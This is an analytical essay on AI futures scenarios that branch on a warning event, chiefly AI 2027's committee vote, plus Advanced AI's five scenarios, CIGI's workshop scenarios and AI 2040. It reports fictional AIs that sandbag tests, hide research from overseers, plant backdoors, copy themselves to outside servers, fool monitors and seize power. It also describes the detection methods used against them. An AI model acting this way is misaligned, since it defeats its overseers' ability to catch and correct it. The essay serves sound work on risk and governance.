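# AI scenarios that branch on a warning event: what the branch points assume and how plausible they are

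## What a warning event and a branch point are

In several published scenarios and role-playing exercises about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the outcome depends on a single moment, when evidence of danger comes to light and people have to decide what to do about it. In an invented but typical example, an engineer at an AI company notices that a model under test has copied its own files to a server outside the company. In one continuation, the company withdraws the model, informs the government and spends a year finding out why it happened. In the other, a competitor is two months behind, so the company deletes the copy, trains the model not to do it again and releases it on schedule. AI 2027, a story with dated events about a race to build superhuman AI, splits in roughly this way, depending on a committee's vote. In the game Intelligence Rising, players take the parts of governments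 and AI companies and face comparable choices.

The copied files are a warning event, which is an incident or discovery that gives decision-makers evidence of serious danger from AI but falls short of irreversible catastrophe. The company's response is a branch point, the moment when a scenario or game splits into different futures.

### The vocabulary

Many authors call a warning event a "warning shot", but they use the term differently. *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss) by making people more worried about later catastrophes. The entry calls anything that raises concern a "warning sign", even a persuasive book, and defines a "fire alarm" as a sign that creates common knowledge of an existential risk. It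 adds that people often use the three terms interchangeably. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for smaller events. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), they are attempts by comparatively weak AI systems to gain power against their developers' intentions, which people notice and correct. His examples include lying to humans, breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources.

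If a warning shot must by definition raise concern, then "warning shots raise concern" is true whatever happens, and a disaster that raised no concern would not count as a warning shot. Defining the event by the evidence it provides leaves open how people react. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a blog post from 2023, defines a Ram as the point after which concern about extreme risks is so high that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". A Ram can occur without any incident, and a warning event may not lead to one.

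The engineer fears misalignment, which means that an AI system has different goals from those its developers intended. The copied files do not prove misalignment, because a software fault or a badly worded instruction could also have produced them.

How much time the company has depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Carlsmith separates several ideas that people tend to group together as "takeoff". Progress may be fast, it may be discontinuous (much faster than past trends would have predicted), it may leave one group far ahead of everyone else, and it may accelerate as AI systems speed up AI research. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a takeoff could be very fast and still follow past trends, with a dozen developers staying level throughout.

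Polarity is the number of actors that hold frontier AI, either one (unipolar) or several (multipolar). Some of the literature instead uses "unipolar" for a world that a single AI system dominates. A world can be unipolar in the first sense but not the second, since one government might run thousands of competing AI systems.

The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the point after which humans can no longer stop the system. A faster takeoff shortens it. A sign that appears halfway through a takeoff leaves at most two years if the takeoff lasts four years, and at most two months if it lasts four months. Some responses are possible even in a short window. Carlsmith notes that a company can quickly decide to recall a product. Understanding why the product misbehaved usually takes longer.

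### Three kinds of fork

A story or game can branch for different reasons. In a chance fork, something outside anyone's control, usually a die roll in a game, determines what happens next. In a decision fork, a character or player chooses between options. In an authorial fork, the writer continues the same story in two ways to show two futures.

A branch point decided by chance contains a claim about causes, because someone had to set the odds, and those odds can be disputed. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of the game Intelligence Rising in which players assigned units of research talent to projects and rolled one die per unit. Under that rule, more talent makes success more likely but never certain. If a single six were enough for success, a project with one unit would succeed 17% of the time and a project with three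 units 42% of the time.

A decision fork instead assumes that events would have gone differently if the person deciding had chosen otherwise. A critic can ask whether that person could really have chosen the alternative and whether the consequences follow. A game provides further evidence, because a real person made the choice under some pressure.

An authorial fork is a point where the author writes two continuations of the same story. The two versions are identical up to that point, so the split reflects the author's choice of structure and doesn't show what would push events one way or the other. Written scenarios often combine an authorial fork with a decision inside the story. For example, characters vote, and the author writes out both results. AI 2027 does this with a committee vote. It makes claims about what would follow from each result, but its two endings are no evidence about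 which way a real committee would vote.

The number of endings in a scenario doesn't determine how likely each one is, so two endings do not imply even odds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) says that scenario methods help planners prepare for futures that are "plausible but not necessarily likely". If an ending needs ten further developments, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of about 11%. Any fully specified ending is therefore improbable, whether good or bad. It is more useful to ask how likely the two broad classes of future are, those in which a warning leads people to avert a disaster and those in which it does not.

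### Who sees the event, and how bad it is

Warning events differ in who learns of them first, but often it will be the AI developer. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US federal government would detect and respond to AI-related threats, examines several emergencies, and in two of them people at frontier AI companies are among the first to notice early signs. Officials then depend on someone telling them. Even the developer may see only part of what happens. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes cases in which a developer can tell that its model has helped a user with a chemical or biological weapon, or that someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but cannot see the resulting harm because it happens outside the developer's systems.

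When a product misbehaves in the open, users and the wider public see it first. Such an event is hard to hide, but the public may struggle to interpret it without the internal records that might explain the behaviour.

A rival state may also find out first by spying. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, and the victims often did not suspect it until late in the game. A government that found signs of danger in a stolen model could not easily announce them without admitting the theft.

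*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-level scale of severity based on how many people an event harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard the harm is to interrupt.

| Level | Harm and containment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain; losses below about $1.4 billion | A coding system wipes a production database after an instruction to change nothing |
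| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure; people pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011, when they treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They then searched 130 works for scenarios in which humans lose control of AI and found 40, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the cost. Eight of those fell under bounded loss of control and four under strict. The scale is rougher than its two dimensions suggest because estimated economic cost stands in for both severity and persistence,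 so an irreversible harm with a low estimated cost would rank low.

A warning event has to leave people able to respond, so it can only be a deviation or a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. But their scale measures damage, which is a poor guide to how much people can learn from an event. A laboratory finding that a model deceives its testers may do no damage and still be stronger evidence of misalignment than a damaging accident caused by an ordinary software fault, though the accident would probably get more attention.

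### Where scenarios and games come from

Military officers were the first to play out possible futures systematically. Avin and colleagues trace wargames to Prussia in the late 18th century, where they served to teach strategy without the dangers of battle, and the British army took an interest about a hundred years later. Designers have since extended wargames beyond troop movements to diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations.

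Written scenarios have a more recent history. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that the oil company Shell used scenario planning to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors, and that accounts of the case published in 1985 popularised the technique in business. One success is weak evidence for a method, especially since companies whose scenarios failed to anticipate a crisis had less reason to publish.

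In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried out the first AI strategy role-play, an unstructured exercise, with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher reworked it over the next two years and, with a larger group of collaborators, made the first structured version of Intelligence Rising in 2019.

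That version was a tabletop exercise, a structured role-play in which participants respond to events that a facilitator presents. The facilitator also adjudicates, using judgement, rules or dice to decide what each action causes. Shorter formats are less open-ended. In a decision game, participants answer a prompt and discuss their reasons. If their choices have consequences at all, the designer has usually fixed them beforehand, as in a choose-your-own-adventure book.

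### What each method can show

A scenario narrative can show that a path is coherent, meaning that each event could lead to the next without a contradiction or a missing step. This is useful because vague fears are hard to criticise. Stix and colleagues found few scenarios that could be priced, which suggests that people rarely write the steps down. But coherence isn't enough to make a scenario a good forecast, because many incompatible scenarios are coherent.

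A game can show what particular people did under particular rules, and there is some reason to take that seriously as evidence about human choices. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices forecast the decisions of parties to a conflict very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. An AI race resembles the situations in which role-play is supposed to help, because it involves many organisations, the options are poorly known, and outcomes depend on everyone's choices at once.

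The result does not apply to everything that happens in a game, though. Players decide whether to slow down or carry on, but the facilitator or the rules determine whether the AI was dangerous and whether slowing down helped. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that in their unstructured games the results of actions depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world, and that they deliberately sped up technological progress, partly for drama. They also asked players to be a little adventurous, with a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening. If players followed this rule, surprises would occur about as often as the players expect, which may not be how often they occur in the world. Games run by the same few facilitators are also not independent trials, so the share that end well cannot be used as a probability.

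### The four steps

For a warning event to avert a disaster through the human response to it, four things have to happen in order.

1. Evidence of the danger appears in time, while the response window is still open.
2. The people whose decisions count agree on what the evidence means.
3. Someone with the power to slow down does so.
4. Slowing down changes the outcome.

Other authors divide the sequence in similar ways. *AI Emergency Preparedness* has three stages: officials receive information about a threat, they recognise it as a threat and take it to their seniors, and the government intervenes effectively and in time. The last stage combines slowing down with its success, which are better kept apart because a company can halt its work for six months and learn nothing, or halt while a competitor carries on. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, treats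 whether a warning shot will occur and whether it will succeed as separate questions, and counts it as successful only if effective action follows.

Researchers have published doubts about every step. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so warning signs may become rarer just as the danger grows. He also distinguishes recognising a problem from solving it. A developer that penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get detected, which would make the evidence look reassuring. On the third step, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which AI developers keep racing after a warning shot unless it changes what they stand to gain or lose.

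Each step requires the one before it, so the chain is no more probable than its least probable step. A broken chain need not end in catastrophe, since the system may have been harmless, or its developers may have fixed the fault without understanding how serious it was. It can also be hard to tell from outside where a chain broke. The company that deleted the copied files and released its model on schedule may have thought the copying was a bug, which is a failure at the second step, or it may have understood what the copying meant but feared its competitor more, which is a failure at the third.

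## How AI 2027 splits on a leaked memo and a committee vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) places the discovery of a danger, the argument over what it means and the decision about what to do in September and October 2027. Its two endings show what its writers think the decision would change. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the result in April 2025.

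### The race before the branch

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. Its main rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company around which the government has gathered the country's best AI researchers. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, then OpenBrain's best model, and uses it for DeepCent's research. By August China has 10% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, and DeepCent is two months behind.

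Both companies use AI to do AI research, and AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 25 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 25 weeks without AI. In August OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. In September a new model, Agent-4, raises OpenBrain's multiplier to about 50, or roughly a year of progress every week. At that rate two months of work would equal about eight years of unaided research, although Kokotajlo and colleagues expect OpenBrain to reach the limits of Agent-4's design before long.

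In August, a small group of US officials plans for an AI that "goes rogue", which most of their colleagues consider unlikely. The government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. American diplomats also consider a treaty under which the US and China would halt research if someone found evidence of rogue AI, but the government prefers to extend its lead, and Chinese approaches about arms control lead to no agreement. When suspicious signs appear a month later, nobody in the story triggers the shutdown system.

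### What the researchers find

The narrator tells the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned, which the characters can only suspect. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas. Agent-4 therefore ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the company's other rules as constraints to work around. It intends to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims, and hides this from the company.

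OpenBrain's evidence comes from three sources. In one test, the older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make a model worse, but Agent-4 improves on some safety-research tasks, as if it had been holding back on purpose. Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, also show Agent-4 "thinking" about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Finally, experiments on models that researchers deliberately misaligned show that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect or remove scheming.

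Each finding has an innocent explanation. Agent-4 does AI safety research, so it has legitimate reasons to think about deception, and the probes are known for false alarms. The experiments show that OpenBrain could fail to detect a misaligned model, but not that it has one. Sceptics at the company add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there is no "smoking gun".

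AI 2027's own short summary gives the committee stronger evidence than the full scenario does. In the summary, researchers discover before the leak that their AI has lied to them about interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), apparently because that research could expose it. In the full scenario, they establish this only in the slowdown ending, after the committee has voted.

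The alignment researchers set out their case in an internal memo. In tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 until it understands what is going on, bring back Agent-3, and use it to design a system that humans can understand, even if that system is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they still have Agent-4 running when October begins because the evidence is circumstantial and a rival is two months behind.

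### The leak and the committee

A whistleblower then gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The article reports the signs of misalignment and reveals that Agent-4 could help make biological weapons, is unusually persuasive and could do most white-collar jobs. People who already disliked AI are furious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda accounts encourage them. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

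The White House worries about misalignment, job losses and how much power a private company has acquired. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. Instead it expands an existing defence contract to create the Oversight Committee, in which several government employees and the company's leaders jointly manage the project. The government could have created such a committee without believing that Agent-4 was misaligned, since job losses and the company's power were also reasons to seek more control.

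The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against it, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover.

Their opponents, who include other researchers and some executives, reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The government could protect that lead by sabotaging DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, but both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

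### Six votes to four, twice

The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If nobody abstains, it has ten members, and two would have to change sides to reverse the result. A single change would produce a tie, and AI 2027 does not explain how the committee would break one.

The story doesn't identify those two members either. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts because of "immense public pressure" and its own fears of misalignment, but the race ending has the same pressure and the same grounds for fear, as one would expect of a fork the writers chose.

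Both branches share:

- the evidence put to the committee, and the fact that Agent-4 really is misaligned;
- a Chinese competitor two months behind, whose own AI also turns out to be misaligned;
- public anger, pressure from Congress and foreign demands for a pause;
- a committee that combines company leaders with government employees;
- the failure of the United States and China to agree on a slowdown in 2027.

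The danger is real in both branches, so AI 2027 doesn't show a false alarm. If the alarm had been false, continuing might have done no harm, and slowing down would have lost OpenBrain its lead with no benefit.

### What follows if the committee continues

Much as its chief executive proposed, OpenBrain announces extra safety measures, which amount to some retraining and a change to the document that sets out how its models should behave. The warning signs disappear, and the leaders conclude that they have dealt with the risk. The safety team can only hope they are right, but the narrator reports that the problem was real and the fixes failed.

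Agent-4 becomes more careful and builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain puts Agent-5 into internal use in November. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would alarm the committee and keeps any from appearing. The committee gives Agent-5 more independence, partly because its members have already decided that things are probably fine. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders advise the President against stopping while America is winning, and he agrees.

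The narrator says December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. The first anomalies appeared in September, so in this ending humans have about three months to respond, and they spend part of that time arguing before the vote. Over the next two years Agent-5 becomes an adviser to government and the armed forces and directs the building of a robot economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty that replaces them both with a shared successor, Consensus-1, which serves their goals. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills humanity with biological weapons.

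### What follows if the committee slows down

The committee keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the memory that its copies share, which forces them to communicate in English that people and weaker models can read. OpenBrain had about ten specialists with relevant experience on the project and brings in several dozen more from outside. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. The researchers find that Agent-4 had made major advances in interpretability and concealed them so that it could shape its successor. OpenBrain's leaders now have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

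In this ending, people slow down before they agree on what the evidence means, which partly reverses the second and third steps of the chain set out earlier (agreement, then slowing down). They reach agreement because the slowdown gives them time to examine the evidence, so a committee that insisted on proof before acting would never have obtained it.

OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but its overseers can see any serious plotting. It is also much less useful, with a progress multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain's lead is shrinking, so in November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power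 rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead again early in 2028.

The extra researchers use Safer-1 to try out new training methods, reading its reasoning to see where each one fails. In January 2028 they produce Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-4, which far exceeds the best humans in every field, follows in April. Some of the alignment team beg for more time before trusting it, but DeepCent is too close behind. In the race ending, AI reaches a comparable level in December 2027, so the vote to slow down delays superhuman AI by only about four months.

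In both endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs then strike a bargain and design a common successor, Consensus-1, to enforce it. In the slowdown ending, however, the American AI is working for its human overseers and reports the real terms to the White House. War is averted, poverty disappears and people begin to settle the solar system.

The committee that voted to slow down now controls the most powerful technology in the world. In their summary, Kokotajlo and colleagues title this part of the story "OpenBrain Committee takeover", and in an appendix they consider whether the members would return their power to democratic institutions or keep it for themselves. They call both futures plausible, so the vote determines whether humans or AIs end up in control but not which humans do.

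### What the authors say about the branch

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, with no particular ending in mind. They repeatedly scrapped the whole draft and started again. The ending they reached was the race, and they then wrote the slowdown as a more hopeful continuation from roughly the same premises. According to the web version, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario.

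AI 2027 also uses different criteria for its two endings. Its appendix "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation" explains that the authors based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way that humans could remain in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore not a forecast in the same sense as the race ending.

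AI 2027 also leaves open whether anyone would get as far as a vote. A footnote to the discovery calls it "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work. AI 2027 says the leading company could easily devote much more or much less effort and expertise to finding such behaviour than it does in the story. It also leaves open how much an AI would have to hide in order to shape its successor. If the AI needed to do very little, there would be less to notice. The September discovery is therefore another branch point, but AI 2027 writes out only the branch in which the scheming is caught.

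Another appendix, "Our uncertainty continues to increase", comes just before the vote. It compares predicting the strategy of an AI that surpasses the best humans in most fields to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. Kokotajlo and colleagues were specific anyway because they thought a vague claim that the AI would somehow win would be much less useful. They explored many other branches while writing and invited readers to publish their own. Lifland describes the same trade-off in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one supplies specific hypotheses, even if each is unlikely.

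*AI 2027* considers slowing down the better choice in the vote, but rejects much of what happens afterwards in both branches. In a closing appendix, it says the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". It describes that ending as a best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and the right people winning power struggles. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, or arguably for something closer to the race ending, in the belief that their AIs will not be misaligned in the first place. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is harsher and calls the race ending "the only realistic path presented".

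AI 2027's endings and its appendices about the branch give no probability for the vote or for what follows it. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now recommend a "verified slowdown", agreed between the major powers, in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly. Rodriguez and Cox describe a proposal of this kind, called Plan A, in an EA Forum summary of a podcast episode. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo still sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. These estimates don't apply directly to the slowdown ending, in which one country slows down alone and no treaty exists until AIs negotiate it.

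### How the dates have moved

In a November 2025 note, the authors explain that when they published *AI 2027*, 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work). Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so Kokotajlo's estimate had already moved later by the time the scenario came out. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (January 2026) reported that he was rethinking his forecast again.

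A later start date would not by itself change the branch, which depends on the gap between the companies and on how fast AI improves once it does the research. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task within 2027, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If the three-month response window changed in proportion, it could last anywhere from about 18 days to 15 months.

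The AI Futures Project's later work, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also changes the line-up of companies. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, because no single company seemed to be pulling away at the start of 2026. It departs from the slowdown ending's account of how OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, too.

### The assumptions behind the branch

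The table lists the assumptions that must hold for the vote to separate the two futures, and where each appears in *AI 2027*. Dates refer to the scenario's chapters.

| Step | What the branch assumes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence appears in time | Weaker AIs and existing tests expose a stronger AI's scheming | September 2027: "It gets caught" |
| | The AI stays where its developers can study it | September 2027: it "doesn't do anything dramatic like try to escape its datacenter" |
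| | Humans can still stop the AI when the signs appear | Race ending, December 2027: "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" |
| People agree on what it means | The evidence is alarming but leaves room for doubt | Summary: "speculative but frightening" |
| | Someone inside the company makes the warning public | October 2027: a whistleblower leaks the memo |
| | Investigators can find conclusive proof after slowing down | Slowdown ending, opening chapter: isolated copies of Agent-4 contradict one another |
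| Those in charge slow down | One American company leads, so one committee can decide | Late 2025: the other companies are "3–9 months behind" |
| | The government takes a share of control before the decision | October 2027: the White House sets up the Oversight Committee |
| | A rival is close enough to make any delay costly | October 2027: "DeepCent is still just two months behind" |
| | The deciders have a personal reason to continue | Summary: they "stand to lose a lot of power" |
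| | The committee could go either way | Opening of each ending: 6–4 |
| Slowing down changes the outcome | Quick fixes hide the problem without solving it | Race ending, opening chapter: "the fixes didn't work" |
| | The United States can make up for lost time with more computing power | Slowdown ending, November 2027: OpenBrain's share rises from 20% to 50% |
| | Researchers can align a very capable AI within a few months | Slowdown ending, January 2028: Safer-2 is "transparent, aligned, and more capable than Safer-1" |
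| | An aligned American AI can reach a settlement with a misaligned Chinese one | Slowdown ending, July 2028: Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide the resources of space |

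## Scenarios that use a different warning event, or none

In AI 2027, the warning comes from tests inside a company, and a committee has about three months to act on it. In other scenarios, the danger arises elsewhere, different people make the decision, or there is no warning. Five questions make the scenarios easier to compare: what the event is, who learns of it first, who decides what to do, how long they have, and what follows.

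The largest set is in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. A fictional American company, FrontierAI, leads the field in most of the scenarios.

### An AI agent that steals $140,000

In Diplomacy, an AI system's misbehaviour brings governments together. FrontierAI launches a personal assistant called Nova in September 2027. Months earlier, Nova had hidden several backdoors in critical systems while helping engineers improve the company's security, and nobody noticed. After the launch, a user presses Nova to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova rediscovers a backdoor, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and begins running scams. Researchers at a digital forensics non-profit recognise Nova's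 style in the fraudulent messages, and FrontierAI shuts the copies down with help from US Cyber Command and the large cloud companies.

The copies had made about $140,000, which puts the fraud near the bottom of Stix and colleagues' severity scale. Still, the US President responds by asking American companies to pause deployments. Governments meet in Washington and agree to fund alignment research together, and the European Commission pledges 35% of the computing power in its new AI data centres to safety and security. But by mid-2028, the US and China have resumed work on more capable systems, and plans for a monitoring agency under the United Nations are still vague.

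A further warning comes in February 2029, when EthosAI, the most cautious of the American developers, announces that it cannot safely release its newest model. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a biological weapon. EthosAI asks both governments to ban models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. Some of the President's advisers, influenced by the Nova affair, now consider AI the greatest threat to national security, while others still think it is China. The two countries compromise by restricting public releases but not internal development.

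Diplomacy's two endings share all the events up to this point. In "Licensed Utopia", researchers learn to detect deception from a model's internal activity and solve the problem of scheming six months later, and governments sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. In "Unstable Pause", companies switch to models that no longer reason in readable language, and alignment research falls behind. The restrictions on release make this worse, because outside researchers can study only older models, which may be too weak to hide anything. In 2031 the US lets FrontierAI run its newest system on government projects, and China does the same within days.

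The endings of AI 2027 differ in whether people slow down AI development. In this scenario, people slow down somewhat in both endings, and the outcome depends on whether the research succeeds, which no government in the story can guarantee.

Özcan and colleagues also list "A crisis sparks international cooperation" among Diplomacy's starting assumptions, so they assume that a crisis would have this effect.

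### Warnings that change little

Take-off assumes the opposite, that the race for supremacy overrides concerns about safety. In late 2027, a few researchers at FrontierAI become uneasy because their new models almost never break the company's rules, which older models often did. This could mean that the new models have learned what evaluators want to see. The company cannot use its lie detectors to find out, because the detectors use older models as a baseline and those models may be deceptive too.

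The suspicion is much the same as in AI 2027, but the evidence for it is weaker. Executives dismiss it, and researchers who keep asking questions receive poor performance reviews or lose seniority. A whistleblower goes public, as in AI 2027, but faces a smear campaign, and no committee is formed.

Two years later, terrorists use an openly available Chinese model, with its safeguards removed, to help them engineer a virus, which they release at a major international airport. Intelligence agencies notice enough beforehand that the authorities cancel flights in time, and a national lockdown stops the outbreak after a few deaths. The public is furious, and governments crack down on biology laboratories, monitor wastewater for pathogens, speed up vaccine development and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. The story describes no new limits on AI, and by 2030 AI systems are running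 entire organisations. In the ending "Loss of Control", those systems turn out to have been misaligned for years, and they seize power in early 2032.

The governments' response is reasonable given the evidence they had. The model had done what its users asked, so the attack was evidence of misuse but provided little evidence about misalignment. A public disaster can therefore produce a strong reaction that doesn't address the larger danger of misalignment.

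In one ending of Plateau, the warning comes after a dangerous model can no longer be recalled. OmniAI, an American company, publishes the weights of a powerful agent with safeguards that should be hard to remove. A research group removes them in December 2027 without making the model worse. OmniAI urges the world to improve its cybersecurity, but few people listen until automated attacks have crippled retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The US, the EU and China then ban publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The ban can prevent later releases, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

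### When the warning points at a rival

In Arms Race, China steals FrontierAI's model weights in the first half of 2027 with help from an employee. American officials soon find out but keep the theft secret. They expand counterintelligence, plan retaliation and stop European firms from selling chipmaking equipment to China. They see the theft as evidence about China, not as a reason to think the technology itself is dangerous.

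In July 2028 China's president publicly offers a joint pause on military AI, tied to Chinese action over Taiwan. The US refuses because neither country could verify it. In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear action, and the US agrees to pause some of its military AI programmes. Verification has not improved in that month, so the US changes its position because of the nuclear threat.

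*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a March 2025 workshop for about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held it with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. One group imagined that the US alone controlled an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work. The group most feared that an adversary would launch a nuclear attack before the gap grew too wide. It also thought that the belief that an ASI existed would matter more than whether one did. If so, news of a breakthrough could serve as a warning event for a rival government and lead it to attack.

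### Scenarios without an event

The CIGI scenarios themselves contain no branch point. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three line-ups of leading developers. That gives 30 possible worlds in 2030, from which they chose five:

- progress stalls, but people adopt existing AI widely;
- AI is very capable and may be one breakthrough away from matching humans at everything;
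- several companies or states each control an ASI;
- a single company or state controls the only ASI;
- nobody can control the ASI that someone has built.

In the last of these, cautious companies build safer systems and lose to reckless competitors. The resulting ASI pretends to share human aims while it gathers resources. Once the ASI can outthink humanity, it is "most likely too late to stop it", and the scenario includes no earlier sign that anyone could have acted on. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend ways to detect such a system as it emerges, and emergency plans that go as far as shutting down the internet. But they consider prevention far safer, since a new ASI might evade detection and then talk people out of acting against it.

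They also chose their recommendations without considering whether governments would accept them now, because they assumed that politically impossible ideas "may suddenly become acceptable". Their examples of such shifts are the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, all of which were shocks. So although the scenarios include no warning event, the recommended policies may need one to become acceptable.

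AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled "Plan A", tries to do without a warning event. In this scenario, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its writers present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, calls it "a wish list".

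Plan A appears to rely on persuasion beforehand. As the AI education company SmarterX recounts the story, AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election because its effects are already everywhere. Data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, most white-collar professions involve managing AI agents, and power is concentrating in the president and a few chief executives. The candidates argue over five plans:

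- Plan A, the verified slowdown;
- Plan B, an American-led coalition against China;
- Plan C, strict safety regulation that uses up America's lead;
- Plan D, a race to superintelligence with light rules;
- Plan S, a worldwide moratorium.

These pressures build up over years, and the account includes no accident or discovery that settles the debate. If Plan A works this way, it avoids the first step of the chain, because nobody has to wait for evidence that might arrive too late or never. The third step becomes harder because governments must slow down without a shock to justify it. Kokotajlo told Axios he thought it was right to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

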